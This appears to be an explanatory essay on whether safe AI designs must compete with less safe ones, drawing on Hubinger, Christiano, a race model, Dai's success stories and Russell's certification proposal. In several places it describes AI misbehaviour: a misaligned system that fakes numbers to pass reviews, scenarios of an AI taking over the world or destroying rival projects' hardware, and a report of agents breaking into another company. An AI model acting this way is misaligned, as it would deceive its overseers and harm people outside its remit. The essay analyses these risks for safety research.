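# Does a safe AI design have to be competitive if regulation and coordination can change the race?

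## What the competitiveness test asks and what it takes for granted

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it want. It is hard because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) observe in *Alignment via Generalization*, a system can get better at reaching the goals its developers set without getting better at doing what they meant.

Researchers have proposed many designs for aligned advanced AI, and they commonly judge each one by whether it would be safe and whether anyone would use it. The second criterion is competitiveness, or how close a safe design comes to less safe alternatives in cost, speed of development and usefulness. If the safe design costs twice as much or arrives a year late, a careful developer who adopts it may lose to a careless one, and the world gets the careless developer's system anyway. Critics answer that this assumes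 a race in which no rule, treaty or industry norm stops the careless developer, and that governments could change that.

### Hubinger's four criteria

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares 11 designs using the same four questions, two of which are about safety. Evan Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

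Outer alignment concerns whether developers would like a model that really was trying to score well on whatever they reward. If they reward answers that human raters approve of, such a model might flatter the raters, which the developers would not like. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the training objective in the first place. A model can score well throughout training while pursuing some other goal that happened to lead to high scores there, so Hubinger asks how the training procedure can guarantee that the model is trying to accomplish the objective it was meant to learn.

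The other two questions come from splitting competitiveness, which he calls "a bit of a murky concept", into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether "a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead" could use the training procedure without completely giving up that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if the proposal works, would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do, such as filling the economic niches they have in mind for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A proposal can have one without the other. For example, a system that works only on scientific problems might be competitive to train but still leave most of those niches unfilled.

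### The lead inside the definition

Training competitiveness is mostly a property of the training method, but it also depends on the developer's lead over its rivals. Let *d* be the delay that the safe method adds, and *L* the time by which the developer is ahead of its nearest rival. If we consider only time, the method passes the test only if *d* < *L*. Engineers can work on *d*, but *L* depends on who else is in the race, how fast they are moving and what the law lets them do, so nobody can find it by studying the method.

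Hubinger puts no figure on a "reasonable" lead. Among released models, leads have become short. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language-model performance, for about a year. Since a rival overtook it in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks. The lead between countries is longer. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures are rough stand-ins for *L*, since a company can displace its own model at the top and may hold back its best work.

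Even if these figures are rough, they are enough for an illustration. Suppose a safe method adds three months to development. A single company with a seven-week lead that adopts it alone ends up about six weeks behind. Now suppose every leading American developer adopts the method at once, by agreement or because the law requires it. They lose no ground to one another, and their main rivals are Chinese developers, who are seven months behind. If the Chinese developers continue at the same pace, a three-month delay leaves the Americans with a four-month lead, or only one month at the narrowest gap in Epoch AI's figures. The same method therefore fails the test in the first case and passes in the second. Hubinger's wording allows for this, because a "group of teams" can hold the lead as well as a single team can.

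Nobody knows *d* for a system much more capable than today's. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, offered a guess on a page that the Alignment Forum now hosts. He compared a project that cuts every corner with one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He guessed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the corner-cutting project took two years, the careful one would need at least an extra year, which is more than the average American lead over China and far more than the typical seven weeks. He supports this with analogies to space probes that no one can repair after launch, secure operating systems, and NASA software written at 100 times the usual cost per line. The analogies make a substantial delay plausible, but they don't establish its size,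 which is needed to judge whether a given lead is long enough.

### Why "do nothing" fails

Hubinger's paper covers only approaches that try to build advanced AI directly through machine learning. It therefore excludes research into a fundamentally different way of building AI, and the pursuit of some other technology powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. It also excludes one kind of coordination. Coordination here means any arrangement, from an industry norm to a verified treaty, under which several developers or states accept the same limits. The kind Hubinger leaves out is global coordination to avoid building advanced AI, which he imagines might follow a persuasive demonstration that any such system would probably be unsafe.

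Hubinger lists these as other possible approaches to the wider problem, so leaving them out limits the paper's subject and isn't evidence that coordination would fail. The paper excludes agreements not to build, but it doesn't rule out an agreement that everyone will build by the same slower, safer method. Hubinger doesn't work through how such an agreement would affect his assessments.

Hubinger uses the "do nothing" proposal to explain why a safe design must also be competitive. A developer who builds nothing has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe, and Hubinger grants that this is quite safe. He still finds it as unacceptable as an unsafe design, because it does not help relative to what would have happened by default. A good proposal must reduce the total risk, and he gives three ways a safe system might do so. It could provide a model of how to build safe advanced AI, be powerful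 enough to assist with later alignment research, or give its owner a decisive strategic advantage to use in reducing risk by other means.

This is a sound argument for building something useful but a weaker one for matching rivals, because the three routes require very different degrees of competitiveness. A developer who hopes for a decisive advantage has to be in front. One who hopes that others will copy its method needs a method cheap enough to copy, or a rule that makes them copy it. A system built only for alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers. The argument also depends on the words "by default", which refer to what other developers would do if this one stood aside. In an unconstrained race, they would carry on. If a binding rule (a requirement backed by penalties, or by the power to stop a product or a training run) stopped them as well, standing aside would have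 a different result.

### The alignment tax

Much of the literature discusses this trade-off as an "alignment tax", the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. An entry on the Alignment Forum describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between deploying an unaligned system and getting no benefit from AI. The entry puts the likely case somewhere in between.

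Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives a way to quantify the alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Suppose an unaligned model answers a certain kind of question well on the first attempt, for one cent. The aligned model does a little worse, and matches that quality only if it produces two answers each time and keeps the better one, which costs two cents. It needs 100% more computing power for the same result, so the tax is 100%.

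Leike's other two taxes come before release. Development taxes are the researchers' time, the computing power and the pay of human labelers. He guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Time-to-deployment taxes are the calendar time between a raw model and one aligned well enough to release. This was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time he wrote. These figures are several model generations old, and Leike warned that the trend would not simply continue, because more capable models would at some point need different techniques.

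The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because a raw language model is not trained to be helpful. When the tax is negative, a company will do the alignment work for commercial reasons, and the competitiveness test hardly matters. But the InstructGPT comparison left out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may carry a tax of their own, and being pleasant to use is a much lower bar than being safe at high capability. The tax has no definite size until someone specifies how safe the system has to be. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines it as the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target.

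Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax, and the choice between them recurs throughout the dispute. One is to pay it, which requires companies or governments willing to bear the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing existing algorithms that are easier to align or by making the others more alignable, until developers would accept what remains anyway. The summary in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry treats coordination as a way of paying, because a group may be able to pay a tax that no member would pay alone.

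Researchers can work on reducing the tax without anyone's permission, which may be part of its appeal to them. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding synthetic text about AI to the data from which a model first learns. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques with a low tax, and stresses that this one needs no new algorithm and seems to reduce general capability only slightly. Rules can also close the gap by making the unsafe option more expensive. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* points to environmental and consumer protection, where governments made companies absorb the costs of pollution and unsafe products, so that the harmful option was no longer the cheap one.

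The tax for making AI safe probably changes as the technology grows more powerful. *Safety tax functions* measures this tax as the ratio of necessary safety spending to capability spending. Some problems have solutions that stay cheap to apply once found, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, like computer security, need continuing effort. Typically, the ratio rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level, and the author suspects that for AI the peak comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A world that reliably pays 10% is then safe only if the peak stays below 10%. Lowering the tax and increasing the willingness to pay it are therefore substitutes, and a shortfall in both creates risk.

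### Three kinds of competition

Two months before Hubinger's paper, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divided the subject differently. In Kokotajlo's terms, a system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if its developers can create it sooner than the rivals or not much later. Cost and date competitiveness together are roughly Hubinger's training competitiveness. Kokotajlo preferred to separate them because a design can be well specified but need a lot of computing power, or be cheap to run but take a long time to get right.

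He also asked which kind decides who controls the future, and found that it depends on how events unfold. He sketched three scenarios, which he offered as illustrations and not as forecasts:

- In the first, a single AI system passes some threshold and then improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. That is mostly a date competition. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses.
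- In the second, AI systems take over the economy gradually across several decades. Cost and performance matter and the date hardly does, so there is time to get a slow method right.
- In the third, powerful factions maneuver against each other for almost ten years, and the side with the best AI advisers wins. Performance decides it, and cheapness counts for much less.

The same safe design could therefore be hopeless in one world and adequate in another. In the comments under *Three kinds of competitiveness* on the forum LessWrong, Christiano argued for a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", since a developer can usually trade performance against cost. Kokotajlo replied that the X would vary tremendously. He suggested that doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the gradual scenario, or to one percent in the conflict between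 factions. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an overhead means little until someone specifies the competition.

Laws cannot change some of the differences between these worlds. If AI progress does become runaway past a threshold, no law will slow it from there, though one might keep developers from reaching that threshold. Other differences depend on how developers behave. Kokotajlo noticed this in an afterthought to his definition, where he wondered whether "date-competitive" should refer to the system that developers can build first or the one that they do build first. He wrote that if there were only a few major projects and all of them behaved responsibly, developers might choose the safer design even if a dangerous one were available sooner.

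Leike discusses rules more directly. He writes that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes "if there is no enforcement of universal alignment standards", and that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He does not assume that enforcement would make the tax harmless, since customers pay less for a weaker model and each day of delay loses sales even for a company with no rivals. He accepts far larger taxes for AI systems that do alignment research. If the research would cost 1% of the next model's budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

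Researchers can try to estimate how competitive a safe design is from its method, its computing costs and the finished system's abilities. This is different from the design's required competitiveness, which is how close it must come to the less safe alternative before developers will use it. Does required competitiveness depend only on the design, or also on the rules its developer works under?

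## The case for judging designs as if there were no coordination

One view is that a safe design should be competitive enough that a careful developer could use it even in a race without regulation or coordination.

Three years before Hubinger's paper, Paul Christiano argued for a demanding version of this standard in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017). He wanted alignment methods to be secure, meaning they work acceptably even when an adversary influences the environment; scalable, meaning they keep working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful; and competitive. He pointed out that it's easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, because you can build a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much you have to sacrifice. Ideally you sacrifice nothing, and the safe system is as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means.

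His precise test is a little looser. He counts a method as a success if the extra resources it needs grow sublinearly, so that the share of resources going to alignment research and running overhead shrinks toward zero as AI systems become more powerful. If a 100-unit project needs 10 units of alignment work and a 10,000-unit project needs 100, the share has fallen from 10% to 1%, and the method is on course to pass. A method that always takes 10% of resources fails, even if every developer could spare that much. Hubinger's test is less strict, since it lets a developer use part of its lead for safety.

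### Why Christiano wants competitive designs

Christiano gives two reasons for this standard. The first is that it's easy to tell that a method is uncompetitive but very hard to tell by how much. If a method forbids developers from using some technique, the disadvantage depends on how useful that technique turns out to be, which nobody knows yet. Researchers can decide that the disadvantage will probably be acceptable and turn out to be too optimistic. Christiano thinks a strict standard guards against this mistake. His second reason has nothing to do with races. He expects a method that works with every technique researchers can foresee to have a better chance of working with the ones they can't.

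This is good advice for someone choosing a research project, and it would hold even under a world government. But the reason it gives for judging designs strictly is that their disadvantages are uncertain, which has no bearing on whether coordination will fail.

The other reason is that a developer can't avoid trouble by using an uncompetitive method alone, because that would require global coordination. Without a competitive method, developers have to give up efficiency to keep reliable control of their systems. By default, the most efficient systems then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who would welcome unaligned AI. Regulation might prevent this, but Christiano calls enforcing it within one country "already a huge headache". Enforcing it between countries is harder, because a country that handicaps its own AI industry may fall behind a less prudent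 competitor.

Christiano later described the same trap inside a single company, in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk. In his example, an algorithm's outputs are especially likely both to make money and to lead to disaster, for reasons its owner doesn't understand. An owner who uses the outputs takes on some risk of disaster every year, while one who doesn't leaves money for competitors. Christiano said the people willing to accept that risk for the money will be "the ones who end up actually steering the course of humanity".

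Christiano thinks this pressure exists even in peacetime. He said in another interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, that faster technological progress tends to bring a larger share of resources. If property were perfectly secure, cautious people could keep what they had and develop technology slowly. But most resources are unclaimed, so a country ten years ahead in technology would probably reach space first and claim more of what is there. A treaty against an AI arms race would leave that incentive in place.

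In the same interview he called competitive pressure "in some sense, the only reason there's a problem", but added that without it the problem might be a third as large, because people would still want to get richer quickly. This was an offhand guess. If it is even roughly right, an assessment that leaves out coordination ignores one of the largest ways to reduce the risk.

### A model of the race

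Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give this kind of race a mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be very powerful. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
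3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. A team can overcome almost any gap in skill by skimping when μ is small, but gains little from it when μ is large.

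Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium in the model, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach it through a ratchet, each lowering its precautions slightly in response to the others.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This assumption is somewhat plausible because developers today know what resources they have but not how hard advanced AI is to build. Since the teams have no information that distinguishes them, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

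If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because the winning AI works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is above 1, every team takes full precautions.

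With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, *s* falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. No team gains from this, because they all cut safety equally and each wins as often as it would have if all had been careful. With two teams, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen full safety. But the model also gives a numerical version of Christiano's point about rivals, since a team that stays careful alone will probably lose.

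If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risk than strong ones, so the danger comes from races in which even the winner is weak.

If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins and needs to consider only the runner-up. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, Δ its lead in capability, and *e* the enmity between the teams. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would make winning worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the runner-up has any reason to undercut it. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. At half that enmity, it can choose 0.6. The lead that allows this caution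 is the same one Hubinger included in his definition of training competitiveness.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following probabilities of disaster for some sample values:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
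| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

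More surprisingly, knowing everyone's progress never lowers the risk, and in the third row it raises the risk from zero to about half. An inspection regime that revealed this information without making the teams less hostile could therefore backfire. In the last row, it would raise the risk from 33% to 42%.

The model behind these percentages assumes that one AI decides everything and that all teams feel the same enmity, so the percentages are not forecasts. Christiano doubts the first assumption. He told 80,000 Hours that the first developers of very advanced AI will more likely be in a world already full of AI that is almost as good, which would leave them little breathing room.

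### What the model says about safe designs and about policy

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. A more competitive design would reduce that loss. If each unit of safety lowers the score by *k* units, a team's score is *c* − *ks*. Dividing every score by *k* doesn't change who comes first, so the race is the same as the original one with μ/*k* in place of μ. Halving *k* therefore has the same effect as doubling μ, which takes two bitter rivals from the first row of the table to the last. The risk drops from 50% to zero if they know nothing, and from 67% to 33% or 42% if they know more, without their having to sign anything or trust each other. For someone who expects politics to fail, this is a very good reason to work on competitive designs.

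The best reply to this argument comes from the same algebra. When teams know nothing, their safety level becomes μ/(*ken*), so halving the cost of safety, the enmity or the number of teams doubles the level of safety, up to the maximum. The model therefore doesn't support working only on the design and treating the race as fixed.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, and agreeing on common aims. They would reduce the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge. They also raise the possibility of agreements to move away from the Nash equilibrium when the situation is especially dangerous. They think people can do little about the importance of skill, because the technology largely determines it. Their model doesn't include a government, though a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*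 proposed adding a parameter for a regulator.

Policy could change these variables, but much of the remaining case for a fixed test rests on doubt that it will.

### Researchers control designs and not politics

An alignment researcher can make a method cheaper but can't get two governments to trust each other. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that doing 10% more technical research in advance would be "incredibly cheap", while a similarly big change in how people behave would be "a kind of epic project".

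The COVID-19 pandemic made him more pessimistic. He told Filan that the collective response was around the 25th percentile of his expectations, even though the disruption was enormous and many smart people were paying attention. When someone described a way AI could go badly, people used to ask him why future developers wouldn't "just" do the obvious thing to prevent it. After the pandemic he considered that question settled, because societies can fail to do the obvious thing about a problem everybody knows exists.

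The warning may also be harder to recognize with AI. Christiano compares a misaligned system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee can do useful work for years. If they fake some numbers one week, the manager can start judging their work over a month, and the faking stops because it no longer improves their reviews. Each such fix prevents the failures seen so far but doesn't change the employee's motives. Politicians waiting for unmistakable proof of danger might see only a series of problems that developers had fixed.

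The best reply comes from the same 80,000 Hours interview. Asked what most affects how AI turns out, Christiano put the difficulty of the problem first, people's behavior second, and technical research done in advance below both. Behavior here includes how much people invest in safety and whether they can reach agreements. It affects the outcome more than research does, but it is harder to change. That difficulty is a good reason for researchers to do research, but it doesn't justify assuming, when judging a design, that everyone outside the laboratory will fail to coordinate. Legislators and company boards also have to judge designs, and they control the rules.

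### A design that needs no agreement works with or without one

Nobody knows whether governments will coordinate. A competitive design is useful whether or not they do, while an uncompetitive one is useful only if they do. Choosing the competitive design therefore seems to protect against a failure to coordinate without any downside.

Christiano writes that deliberately keeping AI at or below human ability would leave "huge amounts of value on the table". He adds that it would be unstable. The restraint, and any safety it provided, would last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to handicap their systems.

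Requiring a design to be competitive protects against a failure of coordination, but this protection has no downside only if the competitive design is as safe as the alternatives. This is the weakest point in the case for the requirement. Suppose a competitive design has a 70% chance of staying under control. A slower design has a 95% chance, but developers will use it only under an agreement, and without one they will build a careless system with a 30% chance. The slower design is then the better bet if the chance of an agreement is above about 62%. If the competitive design's chance of staying under control is only 40%, that threshold falls to about 15%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. But if the only designs that are safe enough are uncompetitive, the requirement rules out every design that would have worked.

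The demand seems to exclude a lot. Christiano says his three requirements substantially narrow the field and most research programs are very unlikely to meet them. The requirements also affect how the remaining designs work. In his conversation with Filan, he described training an AI to report what it knows in a form people can check. Filan took this to mean that people would carry out the AI's instructions. Christiano replied that he would probably use its answers to train another AI to act, because he wanted to avoid something much slower than unaligned AI. He has a point about speed, but the faster arrangement removes the chance for a person to refuse a step.

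Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to the requirements in a comment on *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. They seemed to him very hard to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. If they were impossible to satisfy, researchers would struggle to find that out and might spend years on useless work. For example, they might never find a way to build an AI they know is robust, or a proof that it can't be done, even though the systems they actually trained were robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Shah had some doubt about this view because it rests on pessimism about conceptual research, and such research has occasionally been very important.

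Christiano anticipated part of this in his essay. He saw no fundamental obstruction to meeting the requirements, and thought there was a significant chance that researchers would meet them or have to weaken them only slightly. That is a reasonable bet for a research program, where failure is acceptable, but a riskier basis for rejecting other designs, because a government that has to act needs a design that works at that time.

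### The least careful capable developer

Nine careful developers may not help much if a tenth is equally capable and doesn't care about safety. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that the careful ones may lose ground if they slow down, and that national regulations are insufficient to prevent this. The fear of losing ground also reinforces itself, because each developer can cite the others as a reason to continue. Christiano expects that developers asked to stop would answer that someone else would carry on and "do it even worse than us".

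The careless developer's influence on the outcome depends partly on how close it is to the leader. In the race model with public information, the leader cuts its precautions only when the runner-up is near, so a reckless team far behind has no effect on anyone. Anything that slows reckless teams or lengthens the lead of careful ones therefore weakens the argument for judging designs as if there were no coordination.

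Settling the dispute also requires knowing whether one bad system is enough to ruin everything. Christiano's default guess, which he did not hold strongly, was that if 10% of powerful AI systems were aligned, people would capture roughly 10% of the value they would get if all of them were. In that case, the world would lose a share of the future's value in proportion to a careless developer's size. But if a single system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, even a small careless developer could determine the outcome for everyone.

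A competitive design doesn't fully solve this problem either. *Alignment is not all you need* points out that the pressure to deploy first might keep developers from implementing a known solution properly. Even a method that needs almost no extra resources takes some time and attention, and a developer that doesn't care about safety may not bother with it unless a rule requires it.

### Cheap safety makes agreement easier

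Christiano's best argument for competitive designs allows that coordination may succeed. He expects society to be able and willing to accept some cost for reliably aligned AI. "But the higher that cost, the harder the coordination problem," he writes, and he wants researchers to make the problem as easy as possible. Each party to an agreement gives up 5% if a safe design costs 5% more, but if it costs three times as much, each gives up most of what it hoped to gain from AI and has a strong reason to cheat.

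In the race model, teams are less tempted to cheat on a safety agreement when safety reduces their performance less, which means a lower *k*. Suppose all the teams have agreed on full safety and know nothing about each other's capabilities. A team that secretly cuts a little safety gains in proportion to *ke*/μ and loses in proportion to 1/*n*. For two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) with μ = 1, a team gains by cheating only if *k* is above one half. If researchers can get *k* below half of what the original model assumes, neither team gains by cheating and the agreement is self-enforcing.

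An easy way to make AI safe also gives campaigners something definite to ask for. Christiano told Filan that if the problem has an easy fix, society may still bungle it, but at least everyone knows what the request is. Without a fix, campaigners can only ask people to be scared and perhaps stop what they're doing, which is much easier to refuse.

However, how much each party has to give up is only one of several obstacles to coordination. Each party also has to be able to check that the others are complying. A limit on the size of training runs requires a large sacrifice, but it might be easier for an outsider to check than a technique inside a company's training code that requires only a small one. Parties may also hold back because they don't trust each other, even when everyone would gain by cooperating, as in the game known as the stag hunt.

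This argument is also in tension with a test that assumes no coordination. If cheaper safety helps by making agreement more likely, every reduction in cost has some value, even if the design remains too expensive to survive an unconstrained race. Cutting the extra cost of a safe design from 200% to 20% could make a hopeless negotiation feasible, yet the design might fail the test at both costs.

### Coordination as the fallback

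Christiano writes that coordination may be able to avert the race to the bottom, for example by enforcing regulations that mandate adequate investment in alignment or restrict what kinds of AI developers deploy. He also admits that his requirements may be infeasible. In that case he wants researchers to understand exactly why, partly so that society can build the institutions it needs to cope without a complete solution. He says he would rather have people push back on the strong form of the requirements than quietly accept a milder one.

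He would therefore work on competitive designs first and use coordination for whatever they can't achieve. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be a mistake to neglect technical research just because a really hard problem will call for a drastic policy response anyway. If the problem is that hard, people would find that out through early research, and they would then be much more motivated to coordinate.

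This plan's weakness is timing. In 2021 Christiano's best guess was that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labor obsolete, which isn't long to negotiate a treaty and build the means to enforce it. And if Shah is right, researchers could keep failing to find a competitive design without ever proving that none exists, so the discovery meant to trigger the fallback might never come.

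## The case that the test assumes a race that rules could end

Christiano wants a safe system to keep up with every rival because he expects it to share the world with many of them. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *AI Safety "Success Stories"* compares this scenario with other ways that AI might turn out well. Dai had noticed that researchers who say they want "safe and efficient AIs" don't always mean the same thing, and thought it would help to ask each of them how their work should lead to a good outcome. He described five such stories, and only one requires a safe system to match its rivals outright.

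### Five success stories

- **Sovereign Singleton:** An autonomous AI with superhuman intelligence takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values.
- **Pivotal Tool:** An AI that answers questions or carries out tasks performs one limited act that greatly improves the situation, then waits for instructions.
- **Corrigible Contender:** A semi-autonomous AI has no long-term preferences of its own and acts on the short-term preferences of its users. It competes for resources, and ultimately for influence over the future, with similar systems that serve other people and with any unaligned ones.
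- **Interim Quality-of-Life Improver:** World powers agree to limit AI so that researchers have time to work out how to build a very safe and capable system. Meanwhile, people use limited and relatively safe AI to cure diseases and solve other pressing problems.
- **Research Assistant:** A project that is slightly ahead uses AI to speed up its research and turns a small lead into a larger one.

Dai rated the stories on seven dimensions. These three bear on competitiveness:

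| Story | Capability advantage needed over rivals | Can the AI lose capability for safety? | Assumes strong global coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal Tool | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible Contender | None | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Low | Some | No |

If an AI gives up capability for safety, something has to stop a less safe rival from overtaking it. In the first two stories, the owner starts far enough ahead to give up some of its lead and still prevent competitors from arising. The Research Assistant's owner has a smaller lead and can give up less. The owner of an Interim Quality-of-Life Improver needs no lead, because an agreement holds everyone else back. The Corrigible Contender has neither a lead nor an agreement to protect it. It competes from the start with systems whose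 owners may have given up nothing for safety, so any loss of capability reduces its resources and influence.

Christiano's standard therefore fits a world in which nobody has a useful lead and nobody coordinates. A large enough lead can replace coordination, but political problems remain. In the discussion under Dai's post, someone suggested using a Pivotal Tool to shut down all rival AI projects, perhaps by destroying their hardware, which would achieve by force what a treaty does by consent. A participant doubted that this would make the world much safer, since many governments would want to seize such a powerful and obedient AI, and the attack would already have destabilized relations between them.

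Dai also thought coordination would make the technical work easier. He rated the difficulty of the safety problem high for the Corrigible Contender and low for the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver. These were subjective estimates, and the low rating seems to cover only the limited systems people would use in the meantime. Someone would still have to solve the harder problem before the agreement ended.

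Dai credited the interim story to Rohin Shah, whose objections to Christiano's requirements appeared in the previous section. In Shah's version, AI systems follow human norms and help people make better decisions and develop better technologies, while people stay in charge. If people later want an AI that pursues their values without supervision, they can first reflect on what those values are and solve the alignment problem for that kind of system.

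Dai asked whether Shah also had in mind strong global coordination to stop anyone from building unaligned AI. Shah replied that it was "more of a free variable". He could imagine a world that didn't need much coordination, because the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver might not sacrifice competitiveness. But if powerful unaligned AI were really easy to build, the world would need strong coordination to stop people from building it.

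In Shah's answer, how competitive a safe design has to be depends on how much coordination there is, and how much coordination the world needs depends in turn on how competitive safe designs are. Anyone who fixes one of these in advance is therefore guessing about the other.

### Russell's barrier

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, would require safety whatever it costs the developer. In a written statement to the US Senate, he said developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them.

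Russell returned to this in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compared slowing down to driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that developers could cross only by demonstrating that their systems had the necessary safety properties, as makers of aircraft and medicines already must. In a Guardian article that month, summarized in the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), he argued that if certifying a new aircraft takes more than a year, so be it. He compared the alternative to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests.

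The comparison with aircraft explains why the competitiveness test matters so little on this view. An airline never has to choose between a certified aircraft and a cheaper uncertified one, because nobody may sell the uncertified one. A year of testing costs the manufacturer money, but the manufacturer doesn't lose the market to a competitor that skips the tests.

According to InternetUA, Russell thinks the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system should be about one in 100 million per year, while he says some company leaders put it between one in ten and one in five. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that at the summit, in February 2026, he cited the limit for European nuclear plants, one in 10 million per year, and said that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That factor fits his own limit of one in 100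 million better than the nuclear one, and it compares a yearly risk with estimates that don't seem to be yearly. But the gap is still huge when both risks are yearly. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is 0.5% a year, or 50,000 times the nuclear limit.

No developer could show by testing alone that a system met Russell's limit. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below one in 100 million would take about 300 million system-years without a failure. The developer would need an argument based on how the system works, and Russell admits that nobody understands how current systems work. He told Sinha, in *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, that a moratorium on further development could be very short, because anyone who built a safe system tomorrow would be free to go ahead. It could also be very long, since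 it would last until someone found a design that passed.

Russell also suggested a more modest version to Sinha. Since it's very difficult to say exactly what is safe, rules could start with obviously unacceptable behavior, such as AI systems copying themselves uncontrollably, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Under such a rule, a developer that couldn't prevent another break-in couldn't release its system, even if it was far ahead of its rivals. These limits are much easier to write into law than a general standard of safety, but Russell expects developers to find it very difficult to guarantee even that their systems will stay within them.

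### Whether the developers want to race

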